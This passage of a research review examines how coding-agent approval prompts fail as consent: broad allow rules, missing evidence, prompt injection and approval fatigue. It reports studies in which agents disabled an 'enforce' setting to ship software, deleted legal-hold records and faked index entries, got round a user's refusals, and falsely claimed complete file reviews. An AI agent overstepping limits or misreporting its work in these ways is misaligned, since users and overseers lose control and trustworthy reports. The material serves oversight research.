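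Stricter checks interrupt users more, and users may stop reading prompts that appear too often. How strict a check should be probably depends on the action. Asking twice is worth the interruption before permanently deleting a customer's account, but it would be a nuisance before sorting a folder of screenshots.

A LEANGUARD confirmation also works only once, which matters because some operations have a new effect each time they run. *Small agents should know what their tools do (2026)* contrasts cancelling an order twice, which has no further effect, with sending an email twice, which produces a second message. If an agent sends an approved email, isn't told whether it went out and sends it again, B contains one email and C contains two. The paper describes this as a frequent mistake by leading agents when they can't tell whether an operation succeeded. To prevent this, LEANGUARD records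 the call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while the outcome is unknown.

EffectGuard's method works only if the effects can be worked out in advance, which is often impossible for a shell command that runs an unfamiliar program. *Beyond Approved Actions (2026)* describes a system called Cordon that instead makes the task's changes on a shadow copy of the data and holds outgoing effects in a queue, then checks the combined result before making anything permanent. This would work better for file and database changes than for a script that needs a live reply from an outside server.

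A coding agent's host program usually runs a shell command as soon as the user approves it, but consent can still be stale because the user's belief about the command may be much older than the approval. For example, `git reset --hard` discards changes that the developer has not yet saved to the project's history, and she may have forgotten what she changed that morning. Anthropic now gives its automated reviewer the repository's current status before such a command. The reviewer also checks whether code is being uploaded to a private or a public repository, because the same command can be routine in one case and a leak in the other. The gap between belief and action is even longer when the user has approved a plan whose later steps run an hour afterwards, or has saved a rule that stays in force for months.

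### Approvals that persist

When a developer chooses "don't ask again" for `npm test *`, the allow rule stays in force after the command she is looking at has run. Her expectation of the effects probably comes from that one command, but she is approving every matching command, and their combined effects depend on the state of the project when each one runs.

Anthropic offers a saved rule only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow, but the prompt shows the text of the commands, not their effects. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration lists as its test command. If a colleague changes that configuration next month, the saved rule allows the new code to run without a prompt. The developer's original decision may have been sensible, but it was about the earlier tests.

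A pattern can also match commands the user didn't have in mind. The Codex prompt for replacing "hello" included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who accepted it while changing one word in one file would have waived future prompts for a general editing command. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule for `devbox run *`, which runs commands in a prepared development environment, also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. A rule for `git * main` appears to limit Git to the main branch, but the asterisk can stand for an option that makes Git run another program. Claude Code warns at startup about rules like this last one.

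Many users have approved more than a single command. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a Bash allow rule by hand. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as `python:*` or `node:*`. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a user who allows every Python command has also allowed Python programs that delete files or start other shell commands. Anthropic considers interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

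Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, about 97% of the rule writers had allowed nearly everything; in the second, 48% of them had, or about 24% of all active users. Either way, many people's shell commands could run with almost no prompts. Anthropic adds that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command.

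Not all of these users suffered scope loss. Writing a rule by hand takes more thought than pressing a key, and some developers presumably knew that `python:*` allows almost anything and wanted that. The figures can't show how many understood the rule and how many were just tired of prompts about Python.

The figures also predate the switch to auto mode as the default. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as these but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer who returns to Manual after a month in auto mode may still see very few approval prompts.

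Taking back a permission can be harder than giving it. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without the earlier permissions, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had their permissions when reopened. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

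Research systems were often no better. Only six of the 21 that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others updated their policies based on the user's yes and no answers, and the user couldn't prevent or reverse the updates. Michael and Roesner doubt that one decision can safely apply to all future circumstances.

Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that in most cases where auto mode's reviewer let a dangerous action through, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not mentioned force-pushing, which can overwrite the project's history. Approving one action also does not establish permission for a similar one later in the session.

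### What agents do after a brief yes

An approval may also influence what an agent does next, even if no rule is saved. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested this with three jobs that an agent could not complete without breaking a written rule. One was to bring a store of records under its size limit, which required deleting records under a legal hold. Another was to release software without the required approval token. The third was to send a business partner a customer list that included people whose details the privacy policy barred the company from sharing. Each time, the agent could have stopped and reported the problem.

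In five of the six conditions, the task description ended with an instruction to finish the task, and the agent got a reminder whenever it tried to stop early, up to six times. In four conditions, a scripted user also replied each time the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. The assenting user always wrote "Okay, continue." The questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, before letting it continue.

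| Condition | Rule broken: three open-weights models combined | Rule broken: one commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no extra push to finish | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| No user, extra push to finish | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Delegating user ("I trust you") | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Assenting user ("Okay, continue.") | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Questioning user | 41.7% | 2.1% |

After "Okay, continue", the open-weights models broke the rule in 70 of 144 runs, about as often as when the user said nothing. It is less clear that a question would have worked better. With the questioning user, these models still broke the rule in 60 of 144 runs. On the customer list, the agents broke it less often with the assenting user (25.0%) than with the questioning one (33.3%). The researchers found a significant difference between the questioning user and the other three scripted users combined,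 but the delegating user accounts for much of it. They did not report a separate test of the assenting user against the questioning one.

The transcripts show that an agent's next step can be far from what a user might expect. In the software release, the configuration file allowed only the release manager to change a setting called `enforce`. Agents switched it off and released the software anyway. In the records job, one agent deleted the files under legal hold and then replaced their details in the index with invented entries. A real user who typed "Okay, continue" after a routine step would probably think she was allowing the next step of the plan, and would not have meant to allow either of these actions.

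The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary coding, because its tasks were impossible by design, its users followed scripts, and its agents were under pressure to finish. The agents had to pass an approval step before their first change to a file or database, but that step never blocked a violation.

### Which unforeseen effects matter

Almost every approval involves scope loss under the literal definition, because no one can foresee everything a command will do. But, as in Dougherty's test, the loss undermines consent only when C \ B includes a material effect, one that would have changed the user's decision.

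A host program can't ask each user how she would feel about every possible effect, so it needs a rough guide to which effects are likely to be material. One criterion is reversibility, because people care more about permanent damage. Another is reach, or how far an effect extends beyond the files and systems the user thought she was working on. Anthropic used both when it graded the severity of harmful actions from 0 to 10. A reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code, scored 10.

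*Small agents should know what their tools do* sorts tools by reversibility: those that only calculate, those that read data, those that make changes a later action can correct, and those that make irreversible changes. Its standard for safe behaviour requires the user's confirmation before every irreversible change. Before a correctable change, the agent only has to read the data it is about to change. This reserves the user's attention for decisions she can't undo.

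Much of the reported damage from coding agents would be material for most users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed incidents and demonstrated attacks. Of the cases with a known scope, 42% involved harm outside the project. Of the cases with known recoverability, 40% involved a permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are less likely to report small mistakes they fixed quickly, so these percentages probably overstate how serious the typical mishap is.

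Judging an action by its reversibility or reach can mislead. Reading a password file changes nothing on the computer, but a leaked password cannot be made secret again. Edits inside a project are easy to reverse if the earlier version is saved in the project's history, but some of the reported losses were of work that developers had not yet saved there. Individually minor actions can also combine into something the user had forbidden, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of the auditor. And a user may care about an effect that most people would ignore, which is a reason to let users write their own rules about consequences.

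Some material effects can't be known when the prompt appears, such as those of a script that will download more code when it runs. A user can give informed consent without predicting them, just as a patient can consent to an operation with a known risk of infection without knowing whether she will get one. The prompt could state that the script can do anything the user's account can do and that nobody has checked its contents. A developer who understood that and approved the script anyway would have accepted the risk.

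## Evidence loss: deciding without the reasons and history behind a request

A user can foresee every effect of an action and still not know whether it is justified. Suppose a coding agent working on an online shop asks to delete `test_refunds.py`, a file of automated tests. The developer knows that the agent will delete only that file and that she can restore it from the project's history. There is no scope loss, because she knows everything she is allowing. But she doesn't know that the agent decided to delete the tests after spending twenty minutes failing to make them pass, or that they fail because the shop sends some refunds to the wrong customer. If she knew either fact, she would refuse.

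This is evidence loss, because the request lacks facts the developer needs to judge whether the deletion is justified. She already understands the deletion, so a fuller description of it wouldn't help. She needs to know why the agent proposed it and what happened beforehand. As with unforeseen effects, a missing fact undermines consent only if it would have changed her decision, so she wouldn't need the history behind a request to delete an empty folder.

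### What a request leaves out

A typical approval prompt contains a command and a short description of what the command does, but not the agent's purpose. The description "Delete the refund tests" would be accurate whether the agent had written better tests, moved the refund code to another project or given up.

The approval prompt also omits what the agent read before proposing the action. Marta's agent had read the note asking everyone to leave the staging database alone, but didn't mention it when requesting to run `reset.sh`. After a prompt injection, the missing text may be the attacker's instruction, in a file or web page that the user has never opened.

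If the action uses a file, the user sees the file's name but not which earlier steps produced it. The same is true of other arguments, such as an account number that the agent copied from an old email.

Subagents can make the evidence behind a request even harder to see. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said of subagents' work and instructions that "honestly, you can't really perceive that". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges its model Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. When an agent asks to deploy a program because "all tests pass", it may therefore be repeating a subagent's claim that it hasn't checked.

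A request may also be a second attempt at something the user has already refused. Another interviewee for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Looking for an alternative is often what the user wants, but it can matter a great deal whether a command is a new idea or a way around an earlier refusal, and the user can't tell which from the command alone.

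Most of these facts are in the session, either in the conversation above the prompt or in a log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop isn't a meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change, and that oversight needs "an independent basis for judgment". Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) also argues that users need enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. The agent's own reasons wouldn't give the user an independent basis for judgment, even though adding them to the prompt would be the easiest remedy.

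### Why the agent's stated reason is weak evidence

A language model generates both its explanations and its tool calls as text, based on the contents of its conversation. If a planted instruction or a misread file has led it to propose the wrong action, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake because it draws on the same material. For example, an agent that has wrongly concluded that the refund tests are obsolete will give that as the reason for its proposed action.

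The explanation may also omit what led to the action. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They mostly study this in chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before answering. In a common experiment, they add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, but the chain-of-thought never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

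*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer by way of the written reasoning (prompt → reasoning → answer). In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can also influence the answer directly (prompt → answer). The paper sets three conditions for faithful reasoning:

- **Sufficiency.** The reasoning determines the answer.
- **Completeness.** The reasoning captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer.
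- **Necessity.** Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A rationale made up afterwards can appear to satisfy the first condition because it leads to the answer, but it fails the third because the model would have given the same answer without it. Completeness probably matters most for approvals. If an agent runs a script because of a planted instruction and explains only that the script "completes the setup", it leaves out the planted instruction, which is what the user most needed to know about.

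According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. Inserting hints is artificial, but *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found frequent unfaithfulness in natural settings too. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that the plans and reasons agents give for using a tool may be plausible after-the-fact justifications rather than causes of their actions.

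*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, although models can keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. A hard debugging task may force an agent to work things out in writing where a multiple-choice question does not, so the hint experiments could overstate the problem for coding agents.

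In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested whether models' decisions followed from their reasoning and whether the models then did what they had decided. The models played Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator with a correct reference action for every decision. They almost always carried out their stated decisions, with inconsistency rates of only 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, but their decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning. If the same holds for coding agents, a user can be fairly confident that an agent proposing to delete the refund tests will delete them, but much less confident that its reasons support doing so. However, the study tested only two models, and poker is very different from software development.

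A stated reason can help the user judge an action even if it isn't faithful to what led the model to propose it, because it gives the user a claim to check. If the agent writes "the shop no longer contains any refund code", the developer can search for refund code. If she finds none, the deletion is justified, whatever led the model to propose it. But the agent's statement isn't evidence that the claim is true, and the user can't rely on an explanation that omits influences on the model to include the facts that count against the action.

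### What agents report about their own work

A user might keep up with the history by reading the summaries that agents write after finishing a task. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these summaries with the logs kept by the programs running the agents in 5,851 coding sessions, most of them from Claude Code. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only types of action, such as reading or editing.

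A summary has to be short, so leaving out most actions isn't a fault in itself. More worryingly, reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a user can't treat a thin report as a warning sign. The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as the work departed from that plan. A developer who had approved the plan could therefore find the summary most reassuring when the agent had strayed furthest from it. The researchers couldn't establish how often the reports were false, because the model they used to check claims accepted 37 of the 63 that a human coder found unsupported.

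Smyth and colleagues directly tested whether agents give false reports. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it reached the model. All the files fitted in the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), so no agent had to skip any. Agents still left at least one file uncovered in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't disclose the gap, although the prompt asked it to report how it had scoped the review. Together, these misleading reports made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Another language model classified the reports, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

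Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. If such an agent asked for permission to release the payments service, a user who approved because it had "reviewed all files" would be relying on a complete review that never happened. In a separate experiment, agents covered more files when they were required to use subagents, but a large majority of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

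Reviewing every file in a folder is tedious and may encourage shortcuts, so these rates may not apply to other work. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes researchers identified. That figure is a share of episodes, so it doesn't show how many sessions contained an inaccurate report.

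### Permitted steps that complete a forbidden task

A record made by the host program avoids this problem, because the agent doesn't write it. Hossain and colleagues built an approval interface on such a record, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The interface is meant to deal with cumulative violations, where permitted steps add up to something the user has forbidden.

In the earlier invoice example, the user wants the auditor to receive "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw rows into `report.csv`, which it later asks to send. The user has allowed the agent to send files and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a program that checked each call separately would let the request through. Someone can see the violation only by connecting the attachment to the rows it came from, and those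 rows to the user's original restriction.

Hossain and colleagues contrast this with a local violation, which can be seen from the call itself, such as when an agent tries to send money to a prohibited recipient.

To detect cumulative violations, a monitor tracks the lineage of each file, meaning the sources that fed into it. If an agent writes a file *z′* after reading files *z*₁ to *zₖ*, the lineage of the new file includes the lineage of everything the agent read:

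L(*z′*) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*zₖ*)

This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may not have copied anything from some of those files. A legitimate file of totals would also come from the raw invoice rows, so the monitor has to consider both what the agent read and how it produced the file. Before the agent takes a consequential action, the monitor classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that an action isn't treated as safe just because evidence is missing.

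The interface quotes the user's restriction, lists the exact file and recipient, and shows above the decision buttons that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the user has to compare this information with the restriction and decide.

Hossain and colleagues compared the ledger with the three simpler interfaces described earlier. The 80 unpaid volunteers came from social media communities, and each judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests, for 960 decisions in all. The chronological log and the ledger contained the same facts, but the ledger organised them around the consequence of the pending action.

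| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score (higher is more demanding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Description and exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Arguments, original instructions and chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
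| Consent ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information. The rate dropped by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, and by another 8.3 points between the full log and the ledger, which reorganised the same facts. Adjusting for differences such as task type and workflow length put the benefit of reorganising at 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the statistical model, runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Because this range includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that the ledger's layout prevents unsafe approvals. The analysis was also exploratory, since the researchers had not registered it in advance.

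The evidence that the ledger saves time is a little stronger. Volunteers decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. They also answered more comprehension questions correctly with the ledger (81.7% against 76.7%), but this difference could again be due to chance.

Adding information may help real users less than it helped the volunteers in the table. The two simpler interfaces didn't show the volunteers the original restriction, which a real user would have written herself and might remember. Part of the improvement with the log may therefore come from telling volunteers something a real user would already know. But a user who wrote "summary totals only" an hour ago may well have forgotten it.

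The ledger group still approved about one unsafe request in four. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in both the log and ledger groups. Volunteers with the log also approved 10 of 40 local violations, where the problem was in the call itself and the restriction was on the screen, so some mistakes evidently remain even when no information is missing.

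The volunteers always received correct statements about consequences. In practice the monitor would have to produce those statements, so the researchers tested it separately. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. For one agent, it caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with its full record, 51 when the record of the agent's actions had gaps, and only 16 without its memory of earlier steps. A user who trusted the ledger would sometimes approve a harmful action because the monitor had missed its connection to earlier steps, and nobody has yet tested whether users would notice.

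### Why a full log does not settle the matter

A defender of approval prompts could reply that the host program already logs every tool call, and that a user who can open the log at any time but approves without doing so has chosen to remain uninformed. The experiment partly supports this reply, since volunteers with a log approved fewer unsafe requests. But a user with access to the log may still not have enough time to make use of it before deciding.

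In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, sessions that used tools averaged about 65 tool calls, and only 0.3% of all calls matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as forced pushes. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents and found that only 297 of 1,177 steps (25%) were needed to trace how the agent reached its answer. The rest were mostly page loads, abandoned searches and failed attempts. Labelling the steps took two researchers about 20 hours, or more than twelve minutes per run, although the average run had only twelve steps. A user wouldn't need to be as thorough, but she is unlikely to spend even one minute on a permission prompt.

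People who have time to study the record still miss errors. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 participants up to five minutes per task to check an agent's answer and correct it if necessary, with a step-by-step record always available. When the agent was wrong, participants using an ordinary interface submitted the right answer in 60.7% of trials. With the researchers' interface, which displays working copies of the pages the agent relied on and highlights the relevant parts, they did so in 67.9%. The time for correctly answered tasks also fell from about 168 seconds to 130. The overall gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but participants' average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale.

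*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find. Participants noticed this in only three of the six, although the agent's steps were on the screen. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

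Their second study suggests that learning how an agent worked can make people less critical. Participants reviewed finished tasks using either a flowchart of the agent's process or a checklist of the requirements for the answer and the assumptions behind it. They correctly judged 39.1% of the wrong answers with the flowchart and 65.2% with the checklist. The two designs were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process seemed reasonable. People can miss a badly executed step when the plan is sensible, just as they can miss a mistake about which server a script will affect when the reason for running it is sensible.

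The new interface in the third study combined the checklist with links to the detailed record. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with it and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old. But when participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right if they had used the new interface, averaging 4.82 out of 7 instead of 3.64. With only twelve participants, the true effect on confidence could be negligible or very large. None of these studies involved approving a command, but they allowed minutes for each decision, which is more than most prompts get.

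Software practitioners seem to be aware of the difficulty, though not consistently. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a later survey of 115. In the survey, 73.0% claimed to understand their agents' behaviour fully, while 62.6% doubted that agents did what they claimed to be doing, so at least 41 respondents must have given both answers. The two answers may be compatible, because several interviewees felt they understood the output they could see but not what happened "under the hood". The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits and understanding, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand things.

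Most respondents did look at what the agent had done; 67.0% reported checking reasoning traces, logs or the agent's sequence of actions, and 73.9% reviewed its changes by hand. But 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. When asked what they wanted, 57.9% chose lasting records or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. An audit log helps people work out afterwards what went wrong, even if nobody could have read it before answering a prompt.

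So the defender is right about some cases. If the log had three lines and one of them read "tests still failing, deleting them", it would be fair to expect the developer to look. But if the relevant fact is one line among hundreds and she approves without finding it, she hasn't decided to ignore it. She can still knowingly accept the risk that the history contains something bad, just as she can approve a script she hasn't read. Accepting that risk is reasonable for the refund tests, which she can restore, but unwise for the invoice rows, which she can't take back from the auditor.

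## Fatigue and habituation: why repeated prompts stop being read

Showing the right facts in a prompt helps only if the user reads them. Marta's prompt named the shared server, `staging-2`, but after forty other prompts she pressed yes without taking in the name.

A user with "approval fatigue" may not be tired. Her scrutiny of prompts may decline for at least four reasons, which differ in how much they undermine consent and in what would fix them.

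### Four causes of the same click

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Claude Code's prompts share a layout and end with the same question. If the first forty did Marta no harm, her brain may have processed the next one less fully. She wouldn't have chosen this and probably wouldn't have noticed it.

Fatigue is more general than habituation. Late in the afternoon, Marta would read everything less well, including her own code and email, and she would read unfamiliar prompts as poorly as familiar ones.

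She may also have decided to stop reading. If she read the first twenty prompts closely and found nothing wrong, she could sensibly conclude that reading the rest wasn't worth the interruption. In that case, she is alert and knows that she isn't reading.

Finally, the rarity of problems affects even people who read the prompts. People searching for a rare target tend to give up sooner and miss it more often than people searching for a common one, a known problem in baggage screening. Marta could have checked the prompt for trouble and still overlooked `staging-2` because she had seen no trouble all day.

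| Cause | What would restore scrutiny | What the yes amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A prompt that looks different, or a period without prompts | Something close to a reflex, so even intention is in doubt |
| Tiredness | Rest | An intentional act with poor understanding |
| Judgement that reading rarely pays | Higher stakes, or evidence that bad requests are common | A decision to take a risk, valid as far as the user understands the risk |
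| Rarity of bad requests | Meeting bad requests more often | A sincere attempt at informed consent that failed |

The reasoned judgement comes closest to consent, and it can make scrutiny decline even without fatigue. Suppose a rested, rational user initially treats every possible share of dangerous requests, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. After *n* safe requests, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 7 after 5 safe requests and 1 in 52 after 50. A real user would start out much less suspicious, but her estimate would also fall as she saw more safe requests.

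The rule assumes that the next request resembles the earlier ones. If Marta's forty prompts were for test runs and small edits, they were poor evidence about a script that resets a server. A prompt injection also breaks this assumption, because the danger appears as soon as the agent opens the poisoned page, however many safe requests came before.

### Phone permissions and browser warnings

Researchers measured inattention to permission requests long before coding agents existed. In 2012, Android phones displayed an app's permissions only at installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know permissions existed.

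Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Many approvals would therefore still have been uninformed even if the phone had forced everyone to read the list.

Felt and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that 20% of laboratory participants knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, because this minority might protect other users by warning them in app reviews. Coding agents have no equivalent protection, because thousands of people install the same app but usually only one person sees a particular command before it runs.

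Browser warnings were more effective. Between April and July 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded how users who had agreed to share usage data responded to more than 25 million warnings. Users clicked through only 7.2% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 23.2% of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity.

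How often a warning appeared seems to have affected whether users heeded it. Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and they clicked through the common one faster. Habituation would explain this pattern, but so would sound judgment, since many SSL warnings came from badly configured servers rather than attackers and users were often right to ignore them.

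Bypassing Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks. In the same data, 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third, so the extra step stopped few of them. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. If a permission prompt shows a script's contents only after an extra click, most users probably won't see them.

### Brain scans and a working week

Brain imaging offers better evidence that habituation is a cause in its own right. Functional MRI estimates activity in different parts of the brain from changes in blood flow. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues reported a "dramatic drop" in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning, with further falls after that. Two exposures are too few to exhaust anyone, and they give a person little reason to decide to stop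 reading warnings.

A weaker brain response to a repeated warning doesn't prove that the person missed something, because recognising a familiar image may take less work. Neuroscientists call this weaker response repetition suppression, and Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, note that it occurs with visual stimuli in several regions of the brain.

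Behaviour changes as well. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) combined brain scans with a three-week field experiment. People's adherence to permission warnings fell substantially over the three weeks, but much more slowly among users whose warnings changed appearance each time. Both groups presumably got equally tired, so tiredness can't explain the difference.

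An earlier study by the same team, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), followed people through a five-day working week and found that their attention to warnings continued to decline. Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes the researchers as finding that attention recovered somewhat between days, when no warnings appeared, but not enough to offset the overall decline. Tiredness alone would not explain this, since a night's sleep should have reversed the decline.

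The warning studies may not apply directly to coding agents, because a browser shows much the same warning each time, whereas a permission prompt has a fixed frame around a command that changes. Users might notice an unfamiliar command, or they might miss it because they have learned to ignore everything inside the frame. The studies don't show which happens.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

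In August 2026, Anthropic published a much more direct test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside research firm to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed.

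The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining cells of the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
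| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't plausibly explain a split of 800 to 6. With this many testers, sampling error leaves the human rate between about 12% and 16%.

Judging by the table, these testers would also have added little as a second check. Together, the reviewer and the testers caught 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but just 5.2% of those it allowed, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too. But someone who saw only the few requests that a reviewer had already passed might read them more carefully than these testers read their prompts.

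Testers scrutinized prompts less as they saw more of them. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the reviewer's catch rate stayed about the same.

Of every 100 testers who met the dangerous command late in a session, 95 approved it. When it came early, about 83 of every 100 did. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the long session accounts for roughly 12 of the 95 late approvals, or one in eight. Most of the testers who approved the command late would apparently have approved it even if they had met the prompt fresh.

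That conclusion holds only if the testers were still fresh early in a session. Professional testers may well have arrived with habits from months of similar prompts, and habituation builds up over days. Some may not have recognised the command as dangerous however long they looked at it, and others may have recognised the danger but not cared because the files weren't theirs.

This last possibility is a serious weakness in the study. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a wiped disk. A developer with two years of work at risk would presumably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful.

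The decline within a session could also have other explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't follow anyone over time. Those who had seen fifty prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Their later prompts may have come from different kinds of task. They had also gathered more evidence that prompts were safe, like the rational user who follows Laplace's rule.

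Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused or the reviewer blocked during the study. These numbers matter because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught every unsafe command. In a separate test on its own employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the result.

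Even if developers working on their own projects were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still approve about six in ten of these commands. The figures for the decline are weaker evidence because they fit approval fatigue but don't show which of the four causes was responsible.

### A game full of threats

People catch dangerous commands much more often when they expect them. The software developer Alex Wauters built a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew that threats were coming. The average player missed one in three threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, whereas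 Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

Rarity alone can't explain the gap, because the players had volunteered for a game about spotting threats, each play averaged only about ten decisions, and the commands weren't the same. Still, the contrast makes it hard to argue that people can't recognise a destructive command.

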